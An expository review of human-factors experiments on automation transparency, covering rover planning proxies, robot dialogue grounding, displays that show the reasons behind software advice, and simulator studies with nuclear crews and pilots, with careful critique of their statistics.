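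One of Stubbs's examples shows how this could help. In 2005 the scientists wanted a fluorescence image of the soil in a trench that the rover had ploughed. The next day they learned that the image had missed the trench. They had assumed that the trench was 40 centimetres wide, when it was 20. They also found that setting the camera's position to zero centred the box holding the camera, not the lens, so a centred image required a setting of 6 centimetres.

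With a proxy, a scientist might plough the trench, request an image at position zero, and name the trench as the target. If the trench is centred under the rover, it extends 10 centimetres to either side. The image is 10 centimetres wide and centred 6 centimetres to one side, so it would run from 1 to 11 centimetres and extend 1 centimetre past the trench's edge. The proxy would report this and, on request, draw the two outlines. The scientist would change the setting to 6, and the proxy would accept the action.

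This loop grounds the user's instructions but does not check that the user has understood the proxy, a check Stubbs leaves for future work. It also deals mainly with what the rover will do, not with why its software made a decision. The model covers the rover's geometry and capabilities, so it could not have explained why Zoë skipped its follow-up images. Of the 213 errors and miscommunications in 2005, only 24 were misunderstandings of the rover's capabilities or mistakes in the scientists' plans, the two types Stubbs expected the checks to address most directly. Fewer bad plans might also have prevented some of the 56 cases of bad data.

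### The prototype study

The first study used a simple prototype. Thirty-six graduate students and staff with a background in computer science, in two groups of 18, directed a simulated rover at an archaeological site. They had to clear the dirt from three fragments of a stone tablet and read the message on them. For each fragment, they could send the rover up to three plans, choosing each from a new set of five. Only one plan in each set would reveal all the writing.

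Before sending a plan, people in the proxy group could request feedback on up to two of the options. The feedback was a scale drawing of the rover, the fragment, and the area that one of the rover's instruments would cover. The control group could only send a plan and look at the picture that came back.

The proxy group sent a correct plan in 91% of trials, compared with 59% for the control group. Among the 30 people who uncovered the whole message, the proxy users needed fewer rounds of planning and looking at results (p < 0.001). They rated their own effectiveness at 3.8 out of 5, compared with 3.1 for the control group.

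However, people could have achieved much of this gain by using the feedback to eliminate wrong answers. Someone guessing without feedback has a 1 in 5 chance of picking the correct plan. Someone who can check two plans first, and whose feedback always shows whether a plan works, has a chance of

$$\frac{2}{5} + \frac{3}{5}\times\frac{1}{3} = \frac{3}{5}$$

With three attempts, the chance of sending a correct plan at least once by guessing is $1-(4/5)^3$, or 49%, without feedback and $1-(2/5)^3$, or 94%, with it. The control group did better than this, so its members were not just guessing. But feedback alone could produce a gap at least as large as the one between the groups, even if nobody learned anything about the rover.

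A quiz afterwards tested what participants had learned, including whether they could predict the rover's behaviour in new situations. The proxy group averaged 54% and the control group 45%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Given how much the scores varied, the true effect could be anywhere from a decrease of about 2 points to an increase of about 20. The 2008 paper's abstract says the proxy produced more accurate mental models, but the quiz totals do not establish this.

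### The full system

For the second study, Stubbs built a complete proxy and tested it with 16 graduate students in robotics, half of whom worked without it. Each student sent a simulated robot to three sites in a desert. At each site they wrote up to three plans to photograph a rock with two instruments, a fluorescence imager and a spectrometer, and then judged what was living on the rock. The proxy reported which images would not overlap enough to cover a rock, and drew the robot's path and the area each instrument would cover.

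Before each plan ran, the students predicted which images would overlap, how much of the rock each would show, and how far from the rock the robot would finish.

| Measure | Result with the proxy | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Plans sent to the robot | Fewer | F = 5.45, p < 0.05 |
| Share of the rock in fluorescence images | Larger | F = 4.95, p < 0.05 |
| Share of the rock in spectrometer images | No clear difference | Not significant |
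| Students who identified all the life correctly | 7 of 8, against 5 of 8 | Not significant |
| Predicting which images would overlap | More accurate | F = 10.00, p < 0.01 |
| Predicting how much of the rock would show | More accurate | F = 26.56, p < 0.01 |
| Predicting the distance to the rock | Slightly more accurate | F = 3.85, p < 0.1 |

(F compares the difference between the groups with the variation within them. Stubbs reports the same value, 26.56, for the students' confidence in their predictions about the rock, so one of the two may be a copying error.)

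The analysis probably makes these results look more certain than they are. It appears to treat the 48 trials as independent, although each student contributed three. A student who is good at the task will tend to do well in all three, so three trials by one student provide less evidence than one trial each by three students. The results for the number of plans and the quality of the images were only moderately strong, and they might not be significant in a stricter analysis.

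The improvement in the students' predictions is more convincing, but predicting overlap may have required little understanding, since the proxy had just offered them a drawing of it. Predicting how much of the rock would show was a better test, because the proxy had no information about the rock's location and students had to combine its drawing with an overhead map. Students who made better predictions about the rock also tended to capture more of it in their fluorescence images. Nobody tested whether proxy users could still predict the robot's behaviour after the proxy was removed.

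Stubbs had also disabled many of the features that let the proxy and its users exchange information. When planning their images, students could not define a target, set a distance between actions or mark a group as all-or-nothing. The program treated each site as having one rock of a known size, and every image as meant to show that rock. The study therefore mostly tested previewing and checking a plan, and provides little evidence about whether software can learn what its users want.

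The proxy's feedback was also unusually reliable, because the same simulation program produced both the preview and the robot's actual movements. A real rover's wheels can slip, and its software can contain rounding errors that the model lacks. Neither study showed what happens when the proxy wrongly approves a plan.

### When "got it" is not enough

People can also finish an exchange wrongly believing that the software has understood them. Chai, She and colleagues (2014), in *Collaborative Effort towards Common Ground in Situated Human-Robot Dialogue*, asked 24 people to teach a small humanoid robot the made-up names of six objects on a crowded table. Each person did this four times with different objects, stopping when they believed the robot had learned all the names. If the robot learned nothing for three minutes, the researchers ended the attempt.

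In half of the conversations, the robot only accepted or rejected what the person said, for instance with "Got it". In the other half, it also described what it had recognised, such as that the orange bottle was Eric. It pointed at the object in both cases. The researchers also varied how many of the objects the robot could recognise.

| Objects the robot recognised | Robot's reply | People who believed they had succeeded | Names actually learned in those conversations, out of 6 |
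|---|---|---|---|
| Most | Accepted or rejected | 17 of 24 | 3.5 |
| Most | Also described what it saw | 6 of 24 | 3.7 |
| Few | Accepted or rejected | 14 of 24 | 2.4 |
| Few | Also described what it saw | 6 of 24 | 3.7 |

When the robot gave only minimal replies and recognised few objects, most people thought they had finished, but on average it had learned fewer than half of the names. Replies such as "Got it" misled them, just as the prompt misled Don into believing his files were in the public directory. Fuller replies exposed misunderstandings, so fewer people believed they had succeeded.

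Some of that drop probably came from the software's limitations. When the robot recognised few objects and brought some of them up itself, it was worse at working out which object the person meant next. The comparison of names learned also leaves out the conversations the researchers ended, which were much more common with the fuller replies.

To separate these problems, the researchers repeated the unfinished conversations while someone corrected the robot's interpretation of each sentence. In the conversations that people now believed they had completed, a robot that recognised few objects learned 4.5 names when it gave fuller replies and 3.3 when it gave minimal ones. When the robot recognised most of the objects, the fuller replies made little difference. This suggests that showing users how the software has interpreted them matters most when the two perceive the situation very differently,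 as with the scientists in Pittsburgh and a rover in Chile.

### Knowing the situation without questioning the aid

Operators may not need a conversation if they can see the same facts as the software. Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh (2022), in *Improving Human Situation Awareness in AI-Advised Decision Making*, had 90 people decide online whether to land a probe on Mars. All participants saw six charts describing the proposed trajectory. Some also saw the conditions the computer had supposedly used to plan it, such as dust storms and the positions of navigation satellites. All participants made an initial decision, then saw the computer's advice and could change their minds.

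People who had seen only the charts initially agreed with the computer about 60–85% of the time, compared with 80–95% for people who had also seen the conditions. The latter group was also less likely to switch to the computer's answer afterwards, which Srivastava and colleagues interpret as less over-reliance on it.

But the computer's advice was always right, so switching to it was never a mistake. The experiment shows that people needed the advice less when they knew the conditions, but it doesn't show that they would have rejected bad advice. Final agreement, which here was the same as accuracy, averaged about 90% regardless of how much information people had about the conditions.

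The researchers also had some people rate each trajectory chart as good, bad or uncertain, to make them process the information. These people did not perform significantly better, and they reported more mental demand and frustration. Making operators prove they have looked at the evidence can therefore add work without improving their decisions.

### Asking software about its plans

Later systems let people ask why a plan turned out as it did. *Contrastive explanations* answer questions of the form "why A rather than B?" *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) describes a program that turns each question into a new planning problem. If the user asks why a plan does not include B, the program adds B as a requirement, plans again, and shows the two plans for comparison. The user can then ask about the new plan. A user study found that this helped people understand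 the plans, but it also found weaknesses in the quality of the explanations.

In *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026) tested whether people do better when they can ask such questions in their own words. They asked 131 members of the public to plan a family's afternoon by choosing from 19 activities, each worth points, without enough time for all of them. The software could work out which activities were compatible but did not have their point values, so participants and software each had information the other needed.

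The software answered questions by identifying conflicts between goals, which were similar to the "nogoods" in MAPGEN. For example, cooking dinner and taking the children to a match might both need the evening. If the current plan includes the match and someone asks how to fit in dinner, the software tells them they would have to give up the match. This problem contained 224 such conflicts, far too many to read through.

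One group of participants chose questions from a fixed list and got answers built from templates. The other group could type questions freely or choose from suggestions, and a language model translated between ordinary language and the planner's formal terms. The free-form group scored 20.8 points on average and the fixed-list group 20.5, but the difference was not significant. The free-form group rated the explanations as more helpful and asked half as many questions, though one typed question could trigger several queries to the planner.

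The typical conversation ended after one question and one answer. People in the free-form group who asked more questions tended to score higher, but more motivated people may have asked more and planned better. The study had no group without explanations, because an earlier study with the same kind of task had found that explanations of conflicts helped. The new result suggests that free conversation adds little to performance when people can already get answers to the right questions.

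Other tests combine explanation with the chance to correct the plan. A feature of MissionLab, a program for planning the movements of mobile robots, lets users play back a simulated mission and then guides them through finding and repairing the fault. Stubbs reports that user studies of this feature found fewer unsuccessful missions. In *SHRIMP* (2026), people instructed a robot to do household tasks such as setting a table. They rated the robot as more transparent when they could see and edit its plan than when they could not see it (p = 0.026). Some said they had felt confused without the plan, and others used its list of steps to work out how to word their instructions better. Because the same version of the software provided both viewing and editing, this comparison does not show how much each contributed.

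### The cost of answering the software

An exchange also takes attention, which may be scarce while people are working. In *Transparency and Communication Patterns in Human-Robot Teaming*, Lakhmani (2019) paired people with a simulated robot for a military search exercise. Some robots only provided information, and others also asked for it. People found the robots that asked questions more likeable and intelligent, but missed more targets when working with them. This is evidence against assuming that more dialogue improves performance, or that a system helps people because they like it.

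In a related experiment, Wright, Lakhmani and colleagues (2022), in *Bidirectional Communications in Human–Agent Teaming*, had 32 people identify passers-by while a robot searched a building. The robot communicated in either a directive or a non-directive style, and when it detected a person, it asked whether its assessment was right. The amount of work affected performance more than the robot's style did. People with the non-directive robot did not report a higher workload, but according to Wright, eye-tracking measures indicated that their workload was higher.

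People may not ask questions either, even when they can. Wright and colleagues describe an earlier study by Fong and others in which people steered a robot remotely and could ask it about its state. Most answered the robot's questions, but nobody asked one of their own. They believed they could judge its state from its performance, but their explanations showed that they misunderstood how it worked. People in a pilot for the afternoon-planning study also had trouble thinking of questions, so Fouilhé and colleagues added the suggestions. The free-form group took 62% of its questions from them.

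The proxy avoids some of this burden because its users consult it before the robot starts work. Stubbs counted the number of plans sent, not the time spent writing them, reasoning that planning time matters little in planetary exploration. That measure is reasonable for a rover that receives one plan a day, but an air traffic controller or a pilot would need to know how long the exchange takes.

### Improvement compared with what?

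The proxy studies show that feedback can improve on an interface that offers almost none. They do not show whether feedback restores performance lost when software takes over decisions, because people wrote or chose the plans and the simulated robots only carried them out.

The studies also lacked a comparison with a well-informed human team. The second study, for example, could have had some students plan with an engineer who knew the robot well. If the proxy users had done as well as those students, this would have been much stronger evidence that the proxy can replace the knowledge people get from a human partner.

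Even when people could exchange information with the software, results fell well short of a perfect score. In the afternoon-planning study, only 19 of the 131 people reached the maximum of 27 points. The robot learning names averaged less than five out of six in every condition, even when someone corrected its interpretation of the language. These shortfalls may reflect the difficulty of the tasks as much as a lack of common ground, since nobody measured how two people would have done together.

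## Laboratory experiments that show operators the reasons behind advice

Software can also display its reasons next to its advice, without a dialogue with the operator. Since the SAT model appeared in 2014, experimenters have repeatedly tested whether people use advice better when they can see more of the reasoning behind it.

### A choice between two vehicles

Many of the recent experiments use versions of one task, in which a program recommends one of two uninhabited vehicles for a mission. Gegoff and colleagues used it in the 2023 experiment that counted informed acceptance as a hit. Each vehicle has scores for travel time, fuel use and how easily others could spot it, and lower scores are better. Percentages on the screen show how much each score matters for the mission. Hazards on the map, such as thunderstorms, change a vehicle's scores only if they lie on its path. The program does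 the arithmetic and labels its preferred vehicle Plan A and the other Plan B. The participant then has up to a minute to choose.

The program makes mistakes by leaving out a hazard or miscalculating its effect. If a hazard adds 14 minutes to a journey, for example, the program might add only 10. Only some mistakes are large enough to make Plan A the wrong choice.

A sparse display shows little more than the recommendation. A fuller one shows the vehicles' scores as bars, with a symbol for each hazard the program considered and the amount that hazard added to or subtracted from the score. Participants can compare the bars with the map to spot a missing symbol or a wrong number.

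Most participants are students. They typically practise on 20 missions without the program, and after each mission they learn whether they chose correctly. Operators in the field may not get such immediate feedback.

Researchers time only the correct decisions, so that quick mistakes don't count as efficiency. Participants rate their workload on a scale, either after every mission or at the end, and rate their trust by agreeing or disagreeing with statements such as "I trust the Recommender". Researchers don't ask them to explain a recommendation or predict the next one. Some of the experiments ask whether the program's information was accurate, which is the closest they come to measuring confusion.

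### Two ways to be right

A participant can be right by accepting right advice or by rejecting wrong advice, and a single figure for accuracy hides the difference. Suppose an aid is right in 80 of 100 cases. With a sparse display, operators accept 90% of the right advice and reject 50% of the wrong advice. With a fuller display, they accept 95% and reject 40%. The numbers of correct outcomes are

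$$0.90 \times 80 + 0.50 \times 20 = 82$$

$$0.95 \times 80 + 0.40 \times 20 = 84$$

With the fuller display, operators reject four fewer pieces of right advice but accept 12 pieces of wrong advice instead of 10, which leaves two more correct outcomes overall. The fuller display is still worse if accepting wrong advice does more than twice as much harm as rejecting right advice. That could easily be so if wrong advice can destroy an aircraft and rejecting right advice only wastes some fuel.

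Many researchers also calculate two scores from signal detection theory, which separates how well people can tell two things apart from how readily they give one of the answers. If *H* is the share of right advice that people accept and *F* is the share of wrong advice that they accept, then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(H) + z(F)\right]$$

The function *z* converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The first score, *d′*, measures sensitivity, the ability to tell right advice from wrong. The second, *c*, measures bias, and a more negative value means a stronger tendency to agree with the aid.

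In the example, sensitivity rises from 1.28 to 1.39, while bias moves from −0.64 to −0.95. So people can score better on sensitivity and still catch fewer errors. To judge a display, a reader needs to know both how often people accepted correct advice and how often they rejected wrong advice.

### The US Army's experiments

The Plan A and Plan B format comes from studies by Mercado and colleagues (2016) and Stowers and colleagues (2020), in which people planned for several uninhabited vehicles at once. In the 2016 study, the program always recommended Plan A, but Plan B was better in three of every eight missions. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) reports that people in these studies used the advice more accurately when they saw more of the reasoning, without taking longer or reporting more workload.

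Another Army experiment was less encouraging. In *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member* (Boyce, Chen and colleagues, 2015), 45 students monitored a simulated robot vehicle accompanying a squad of soldiers. One group saw only the robot's current status, another also saw its reasoning, and a third saw all of this plus its projections and uncertainty. The groups did not differ significantly in situation awareness or workload. Trust rose during the session only in the group that saw status and reasoning. With about 15 students in each group, the experiment could have missed moderate differences.

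In *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (2017), Wright, Chen and colleagues tested how giving reasons for advice affects people who have other tasks to do. Participants guided a convoy of three vehicles through a simulated town while watching camera images for threats and answering questions from headquarters. A program called RoboLeader suggested route changes to avoid hazards. Six of its 18 suggestions over three missions were wrong.

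In the first experiment, three groups of 20 people each saw a different kind of message. One group saw only the suggestion. Another also saw a short reason, such as a possible bomb on the route. The third saw the suggestion, the reason and how long ago the program had received the report, for example one hour. A second experiment repeated the comparison with 60 more people, but its map showed hazards on the proposed route as well as the current one. RoboLeader's reasons also covered both routes and explained how it had weighed them.

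| What RoboLeader's message contained | Wrong suggestions accepted, of 6 (first experiment) | Right suggestions rejected, of 12 (first experiment) | Wrong suggestions accepted, of 6 (second experiment) | Right suggestions rejected, of 12 (second experiment) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestion only | 3.25 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 3.75 |
| Suggestion and reason | 1.14 | 1.10 | 0.90 | 3.80 |
| Suggestion, reason and age of report | 2.65 | 0.75 | 1.50 | 3.10 |

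In the first experiment, giving the reason cut the number of wrong suggestions people accepted by about two thirds. Of the eight people who accepted all six wrong suggestions, six had seen no reasons. Headquarters had already told everyone whether each hazard was real or had cleared, so they could have caught the errors without the reasons. The reason probably helped by naming the hazard that RoboLeader was reacting to, so people knew which message to check.

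Adding the age of the report brought back most of the errors. Wright and colleagues suggest that the extra information was ambiguous, since people were not told how old a report had to be before they should doubt it, and that they responded by deferring to the program. This is plausible, but the experiment did not test how people interpreted the times.

Trust ratings were a poor guide to which message worked best. The people who saw only the suggestion and reason made the fewest errors but gave the lowest trust ratings, averaging 54 on a scale from 12 to 84. Those who also saw the age of the report averaged 62 but accepted more than twice as many wrong suggestions.

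In the second experiment, the differences between the messages were not significant. On average, even people who saw no reasons accepted only one wrong suggestion, but they also rejected almost four right ones. They caught more errors than the equivalent group in the first experiment but had a lower total score, 13.2 out of 18 compared with 14.1.

Sensitivity helps to separate these effects, though group averages give only a rough value for it. In the first experiment it was about 1.4 for people who saw only the suggestion and 2.2 for people who also saw the reason, so the reason made people better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones. Sensitivity was about 1.5 for people in the second experiment who saw only the suggestion, close to the 1.4 in the first. Seeing hazards on both routes seems mainly to have made them readier to say no.

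### More right advice accepted, but no more errors caught

Researchers at the University of Western Australia have since tested the display of reasons on larger samples, using the two-vehicle task. In their 2023 experiment, Gegoff and colleagues also varied how reliable the program was. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft added a statement of the program's confidence. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments in which participants could sometimes choose how much to see.

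The table shows how results changed when people used the fuller display instead of the sparser one. Cohen's *d* measures a difference in standard deviations, and researchers usually treat 0.2 as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large.

| Experiment | Participants | Reliability of the program | Right advice accepted | Tendency to agree with the program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varying reliability, 2023 | 193 | 65% or 90% | 94%, up from 88% | Not reported |
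| Displayed confidence, 2024 | 131 | 75% | Higher (*d* = 0.70 without confidence ratings, 0.57 with them) | Stronger (*d* = 0.63 and 0.45) |
| Choice of display, 2025, first experiment | 73 | 80% | 92%, up from 88% (*d* = 0.43) | Stronger (*d* = 0.54) |
| Choice of display, 2025, second experiment | 88 | 80% | Higher (*d* = 0.46) | No clear change |

(The 2023 figures count only informed acceptance.)

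The fuller display did not clearly increase the share of wrong advice that people rejected in any of the four experiments. The results therefore resemble the invented example, except that people caught about the same share of errors with either display.

People also worked faster with the fuller display in most of these comparisons. In the 2023 study, they took an average of 13.5 seconds to reach a correct decision, versus 18 with the sparser display, and rated their workload at 53 out of 100 instead of 58. The fuller display spared them some calculation. Gegoff and colleagues also credit its simple symbols and graphs, since other studies have often explained the advice in text.

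The 2023 experiment gives the best evidence that reasons can prevent disuse. With the sparser display, people scored fewer hits when the program was 65% reliable than when it was 90% reliable, a large difference (*d* = 1.06). With the fuller display, the difference was not significant. Gegoff and colleagues conclude that people could judge each recommendation on its merits instead of relying on the program's record. Part of the gain may simply be because the fuller display also made it easier to judge whether the information was accurate, which a hit required.

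The fuller display did not give the same protection against misuse. People who used it rejected 76% of the wrong advice from the less reliable program but only 65% from the more reliable one (*d* = 0.43), although the screen showed the evidence of each mistake in both cases. People probably checked less carefully once they had learned that the program was usually right, but they may also have looked at the evidence without taking it in, as some of the students in the life-support experiments did. Gegoff and colleagues had no eye-tracking data to distinguish these explanations. The 65% figure is also imprecise, because the more reliable program gave inaccurate information in only 12 of its 120 missions and still made the right recommendation in some of those.

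People may need practice to benefit from the fuller display. In the second 2025 experiment, participants worked through three sets of 50 missions with different displays. The fuller display gave no clear advantage over the sparser one in participants' first set, but in their last set it improved sensitivity (*d* = 0.60) and made correct decisions faster (*d* = 0.66). A short experiment with beginners could therefore underestimate how useful displayed reasons are to someone who works with them every day.

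### Displaying the program's confidence

If people check less when a program is usually right, a warning that it might be wrong this time could prompt them to look harder. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft tested this with 131 participants. On each mission, they told 67 of them whether the program was "highly" or "somewhat" confident. The researchers had explained during training that these meant 90% and 60% confident.

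The confidence ratings did not improve accuracy, speed, workload or trust overall, although people paid attention to them. When a rating showed only moderate confidence, people rejected more of the program's wrong advice, but they also rejected more of its right advice, took longer and reported more workload. When a rating showed high confidence, the opposite happened. The two ratings were about equally common, so the effects roughly cancelled out.

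People could use the ratings to judge how often to agree, but not which recommendations to reject. Advice with the lower rating was still right 60% of the time, so someone who always rejected it would have been wrong more often than right. In an earlier study by McGuirl and Sarter, pilots used an aid for dealing with ice on the aircraft. When the aid's confidence was low, its advice was right only 25% of the time, so rejecting it was a good rule. Pilots who saw the aid's confidence were less likely to follow wrong advice.

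Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft expected a low rating to prompt participants to examine the program's reasoning, which would have made the fuller display more useful on those missions. They found no evidence of this. Participants seem to have treated a low rating as a reason to agree less rather than to examine the reasoning.

### Whether people want to see the reasons

In their 2025 experiments on choice, Tatasciore and colleagues expected people to read the reasons more carefully if they had asked for them. For one set of missions, participants could choose the fuller display whenever they wanted, without losing time or money. They chose it on only 39% of missions in the first experiment and 43% in the second, where 21 of the 88 participants never used it and 12 always did.

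When participants could choose whether to see the reasons behind the advice, they asked for them selectively. In the first experiment, they rated each mission's difficulty from 1 to 10 before choosing a display, and the missions for which they wanted the reasons averaged 5.5, compared with 3.9 for the others. But having the choice did not make them more accurate than having either display all the time, and in the first experiment they reported more workload when they had to choose.

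Participants asked for the reasons about as often on high-risk missions (40%) as on low-risk ones (37%), although a mistake on a high-risk mission lost them more of their bonus. The difference in how often they asked was not significant.

By contrast, *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues, 2023) found that higher stakes did lead to more checking. Participants could verify the program's advice with a calculator, but each use took a small penalty from their earnings. When a decision carried more risk, they used the calculator more, rejected more wrong advice and reported more workload. The two studies' results may differ because people see a calculator as a way to check the program, but see the program's reasons as part of its advice.

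Loft and colleagues also compared two levels of transparency. People who saw more of the program's reasoning used the calculator less, but their decisions were no more accurate. The researchers count the reduced checking as a benefit because it saved time without making decisions worse, which is fair for this task. But a display of the program's reasoning may repeat mistakes that an independent calculation would catch. Where undetected errors could have serious consequences, people who rely on the display instead of the calculator may be giving up some protection.

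### Reasons without a recommendation

If people defer to recommendations too readily, a designer could leave out the recommendation and display only the information behind it, so that the operator has to use that information to decide. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Deciphering Automation Transparency* with 142 students, who each did 60 missions with recommendations and 60 without. One group saw no additional information, another saw the program's final scores for each vehicle, and a third saw both the scores and how the program had calculated them.

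People examined the information slightly more carefully when they had no recommendation. They correctly judged whether it was accurate 94% of the time, compared with 93% when they had one. The difference was statistically significant but too small to matter much in practice.

People who had the additional information along with a recommendation chose the right vehicle 91% of the time, significantly more often than people who had only the recommendation (*d* = 0.50). Without a recommendation, people who had the information were right 86% of the time, no better than people who had neither. The experiment does not establish that the information helps only alongside a recommendation, because a direct test found no significant difference between its benefit with a recommendation and its benefit without one (*p* = 0.28). The results give designers little reason to expect better decisions from removing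 the recommendation.

Students who saw the program's recommendation and the information behind it also did better than either the program or students alone. They chose the right vehicle on 91% of missions, compared with 82.5% for the program and 86% for students working without help in training. The students were good enough at the task to correct some of the program's mistakes, and the program helped them avoid some of their own.

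### Reasons that people can check

The result was different when people were bad at the task on their own. *Supporting detection of hostile intentions* (Patton, Wickens and colleagues, 2023) describes an online experiment in which people steered a ship on a simulated radar screen and had to work out which of six other ships was hostile. The hostile ship either hunted theirs by closing in or shadowed it by copying its movements. About a quarter of every ship's moves were random, so people had to watch many moves before they could be sure. Working alone, they were right only about half the time.

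In an experiment with 126 participants, an aid that highlighted the most likely suspect was right 87% of the time and raised people's accuracy to 75%. Half of the participants also saw a sentence giving the reason, for example that a ship had shadowed theirs on 13 of the last 15 moves. They trusted the aid more than the other participants did (*d* = 0.37), but they were not significantly more accurate (*d* = 0.13). When the aid was wrong, they followed it 74% of the time, compared with 68% for people who saw no reasons, but this difference was not significant either.

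The participants noticed the sentence. When it first appeared, they paused for 2.3 seconds before their next move, compared with 1.7 seconds before the previous one. Patton and colleagues suggest that the sentence may have told them nothing new. Once people had found the right ship, they correctly identified its behaviour 93% of the time, whether or not they had seen the sentence. Keeping track of so many movements may also have left them little capacity to use it.

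The sentence was also hard to check. To confirm that a ship had copied 13 of the last 15 moves, a participant would have had to remember all 15 for both ships. In the vehicle task, by contrast, the hazards stayed on the map while the participant looked at the program's calculations, and the convoy's operators could compare RoboLeader's reason with a message from headquarters. Reasons seem to help most when operators can compare them with something they already know or can look up.

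An explanation can still persuade operators who cannot make such a comparison. The ship experiment shows that an explanation can increase trust without making people any better at judging the advice. A detailed but incomplete explanation may be especially persuasive, because it can look thorough even when the software has overlooked something important.

The experiments compared here differ in many other ways, including task difficulty and how they presented the reasons. A better test would give all participants the same advice and reasons, but show only some of them the evidence needed to check those reasons.

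However, people who are able to check advice can still accept it when it is wrong. In the 2023 vehicle experiment, people with the fuller display could compare every calculation with the map, yet they accepted about a third of the wrong advice from the more reliable program, even though feedback after every mission had shown them its mistakes. By contrast, a single early failure had kept most of the life-support students checking.

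## Simulator studies and surveys with working operators

The students in the two-vehicle experiments could check a program's reasons only against what they had recently learned about the task. Working operators can check them against years of experience, so they should be quicker to notice a reason that makes no sense. But they may also need an explanation less, and may already have a different answer in mind.

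Few researchers have tested explanations on working operators. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022), a literature review, found 17 experiments on transparency in safety-critical work. Only four used people with experience of the job, and in two of those the job was driving a car. The other two tested nuclear operators and airline pilots.

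### Nuclear crews

*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments in which licensed crews ran a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant. Two examined automation inside individual parts of the plant, such as controllers that adjust equipment and interlocks that block an action until it is safe. Such automation can hide a fault by compensating for it, as the autopilot did on the 747 that lost power in one engine.

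The transparent version marked automatic activity next to each component on the crew's displays, let the crew follow the controllers in detail, and gave visual and spoken messages about what the automation was doing. According to the review by van de Merwe and colleagues, crews with this version responded faster to faults, detected more deviations in the plant and achieved more of their goals. They also rated the task as less complex, which was the measure of workload.

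The results for awareness depended on whether the crews learned the reason for a failure. In the first experiment, the feedback covered only which equipment had failed, and the crews' awareness did not improve. In the second, some of the spoken feedback also explained why it had failed. Operators rated their awareness higher with these explanations than with feedback that left out the reason or with no spoken feedback. However, both experiments measured awareness with a self-rating questionnaire, which van de Merwe and colleagues suggest may measure confidence instead.

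In the third experiment, software carried out the procedures for starting up a whole plant, and the crews watched and stepped in when it was interrupted. The transparent version added separate displays that listed the software's past, current and remaining actions. Awareness, workload and success in reaching the goals did not change, but crews with the extra displays detected fewer deviations and checked the plant's systems less often.

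Skraaning and Jamieson therefore warn designers not to assume that transparency helps with software that runs procedures by itself. The separate displays may have drawn the crews' attention away from the plant, which would explain the missed deviations. The displays also differed in content. A marking beside a valve gives the crew information about the plant as well as the automation, while a list of completed steps is mostly about the software.

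The laboratory ran its full-scale experiments between 1997 and 2010, according to *Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants* (Skraaning, 2024). Its newer studies test one operator at a time on a smaller simulator, using failures that the automation conceals or does not detect.

### Airline pilots choosing where to land

Sadler, Battiste and colleagues, in *Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement*, tested a NASA program that recommends where to land an aircraft that cannot reach its destination. The 12 participants were airline pilots, all but one with more than 10,000 hours of flying. They acted as ground operators helping aircraft with reduced crews, a role that did not yet exist. In each of six scenarios, they had to divert six aircraft under time pressure.

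The simplest display gave the recommended airport and runway. A fuller one added the chance of landing on the first attempt (for example, 55%). The fullest also described the conditions en route, on approach and at landing that had led to the recommendation. With all three displays, pilots could look up the weather reports and approach charts that the program used.

Trust ratings were lowest with the simplest display and highest with the fullest. Pilots checked the reports or charts for 62–65% of recommendations with the simplest display, but for only 28–44% with the other two. When the program rated its recommendation as low-risk, they looked at alternative airports 74% of the time with the simplest display, but only 38% and 37% of the time with the others. When even the program's best option was risky, they looked at alternatives about three quarters of the time with every display. So the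 pilots seem to have believed the program's risk estimate without believing that it had found the best airport.

Most of the change in checking came from the percentage alone, and adding the reasons made almost no further difference. Pilots did not always take in the reasons. In an interview afterwards, one pilot who had seen the full explanations in two of the six scenarios proposed a way for the program to make its decisions that was effectively the one it already used.

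The paper's abstract also says that pilots agreed with the program more often when they saw more of its reasoning, but the effect was not statistically significant. Agreement was high throughout, between 73% and 95%. The program always recommended the best option by its own calculations, so checking less did not make the pilots' decisions worse. The experiment therefore cannot show whether they would have caught a bad recommendation. It also did not measure workload or situation awareness.

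### Army aviators and automation that takes over tasks

Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2026) tested 24 Army aviators at the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory for *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*. The aviators averaged about 2,600 flight hours, but the simulation was much simpler than a cockpit. On a desktop computer, they simultaneously kept a moving circle on a target, responded to warning lights, retuned a radio when they heard their call sign, and balanced the fuel in two tanks. A program estimated their workload and could take over any of these tasks, performing it about as well as a novice or slightly better.

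The transparent display had a panel showing the estimated workload and the thresholds at which the program would take over a task or hand one back. It also let the aviators adjust the program's decisions to some extent. The opaque display had only a switch for each task. With voluntary handoff, a switch changed colour to suggest transferring a task, and the aviator decided whether to do so. With forced handoff, the program transferred the task, and the aviator could not reverse it. Each aviator spent ten minutes with each of the four combinations of display and handoff.

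Vogl and colleagues conclude that the transparent display increased workload and reduced awareness, and they recommend opaque displays with voluntary handoff. Their averages do not fit the conclusion about workload.

| Measure | Opaque, forced | Opaque, voluntary | Transparent, forced | Transparent, voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rated workload, out of 100 | 61.1 | 61.8 | 62.2 | 59.9 |
| Multitasking efficiency (higher is better) | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
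| Comprehension questions, out of 1 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Projection questions, out of 1 | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |

(Vogl and colleagues reverse the sign of the multitasking score so that a higher value means more workload. The table restores the original direction.)

The aviators rated their workload about the same in all four conditions. With the transparent display, they multitasked more efficiently and did much better on questions about what would happen next (both p < 0.001). They also responded slightly better to the warning lights, but did worse on questions about what the current situation meant (p = 0.006), mainly when handoff was forced.

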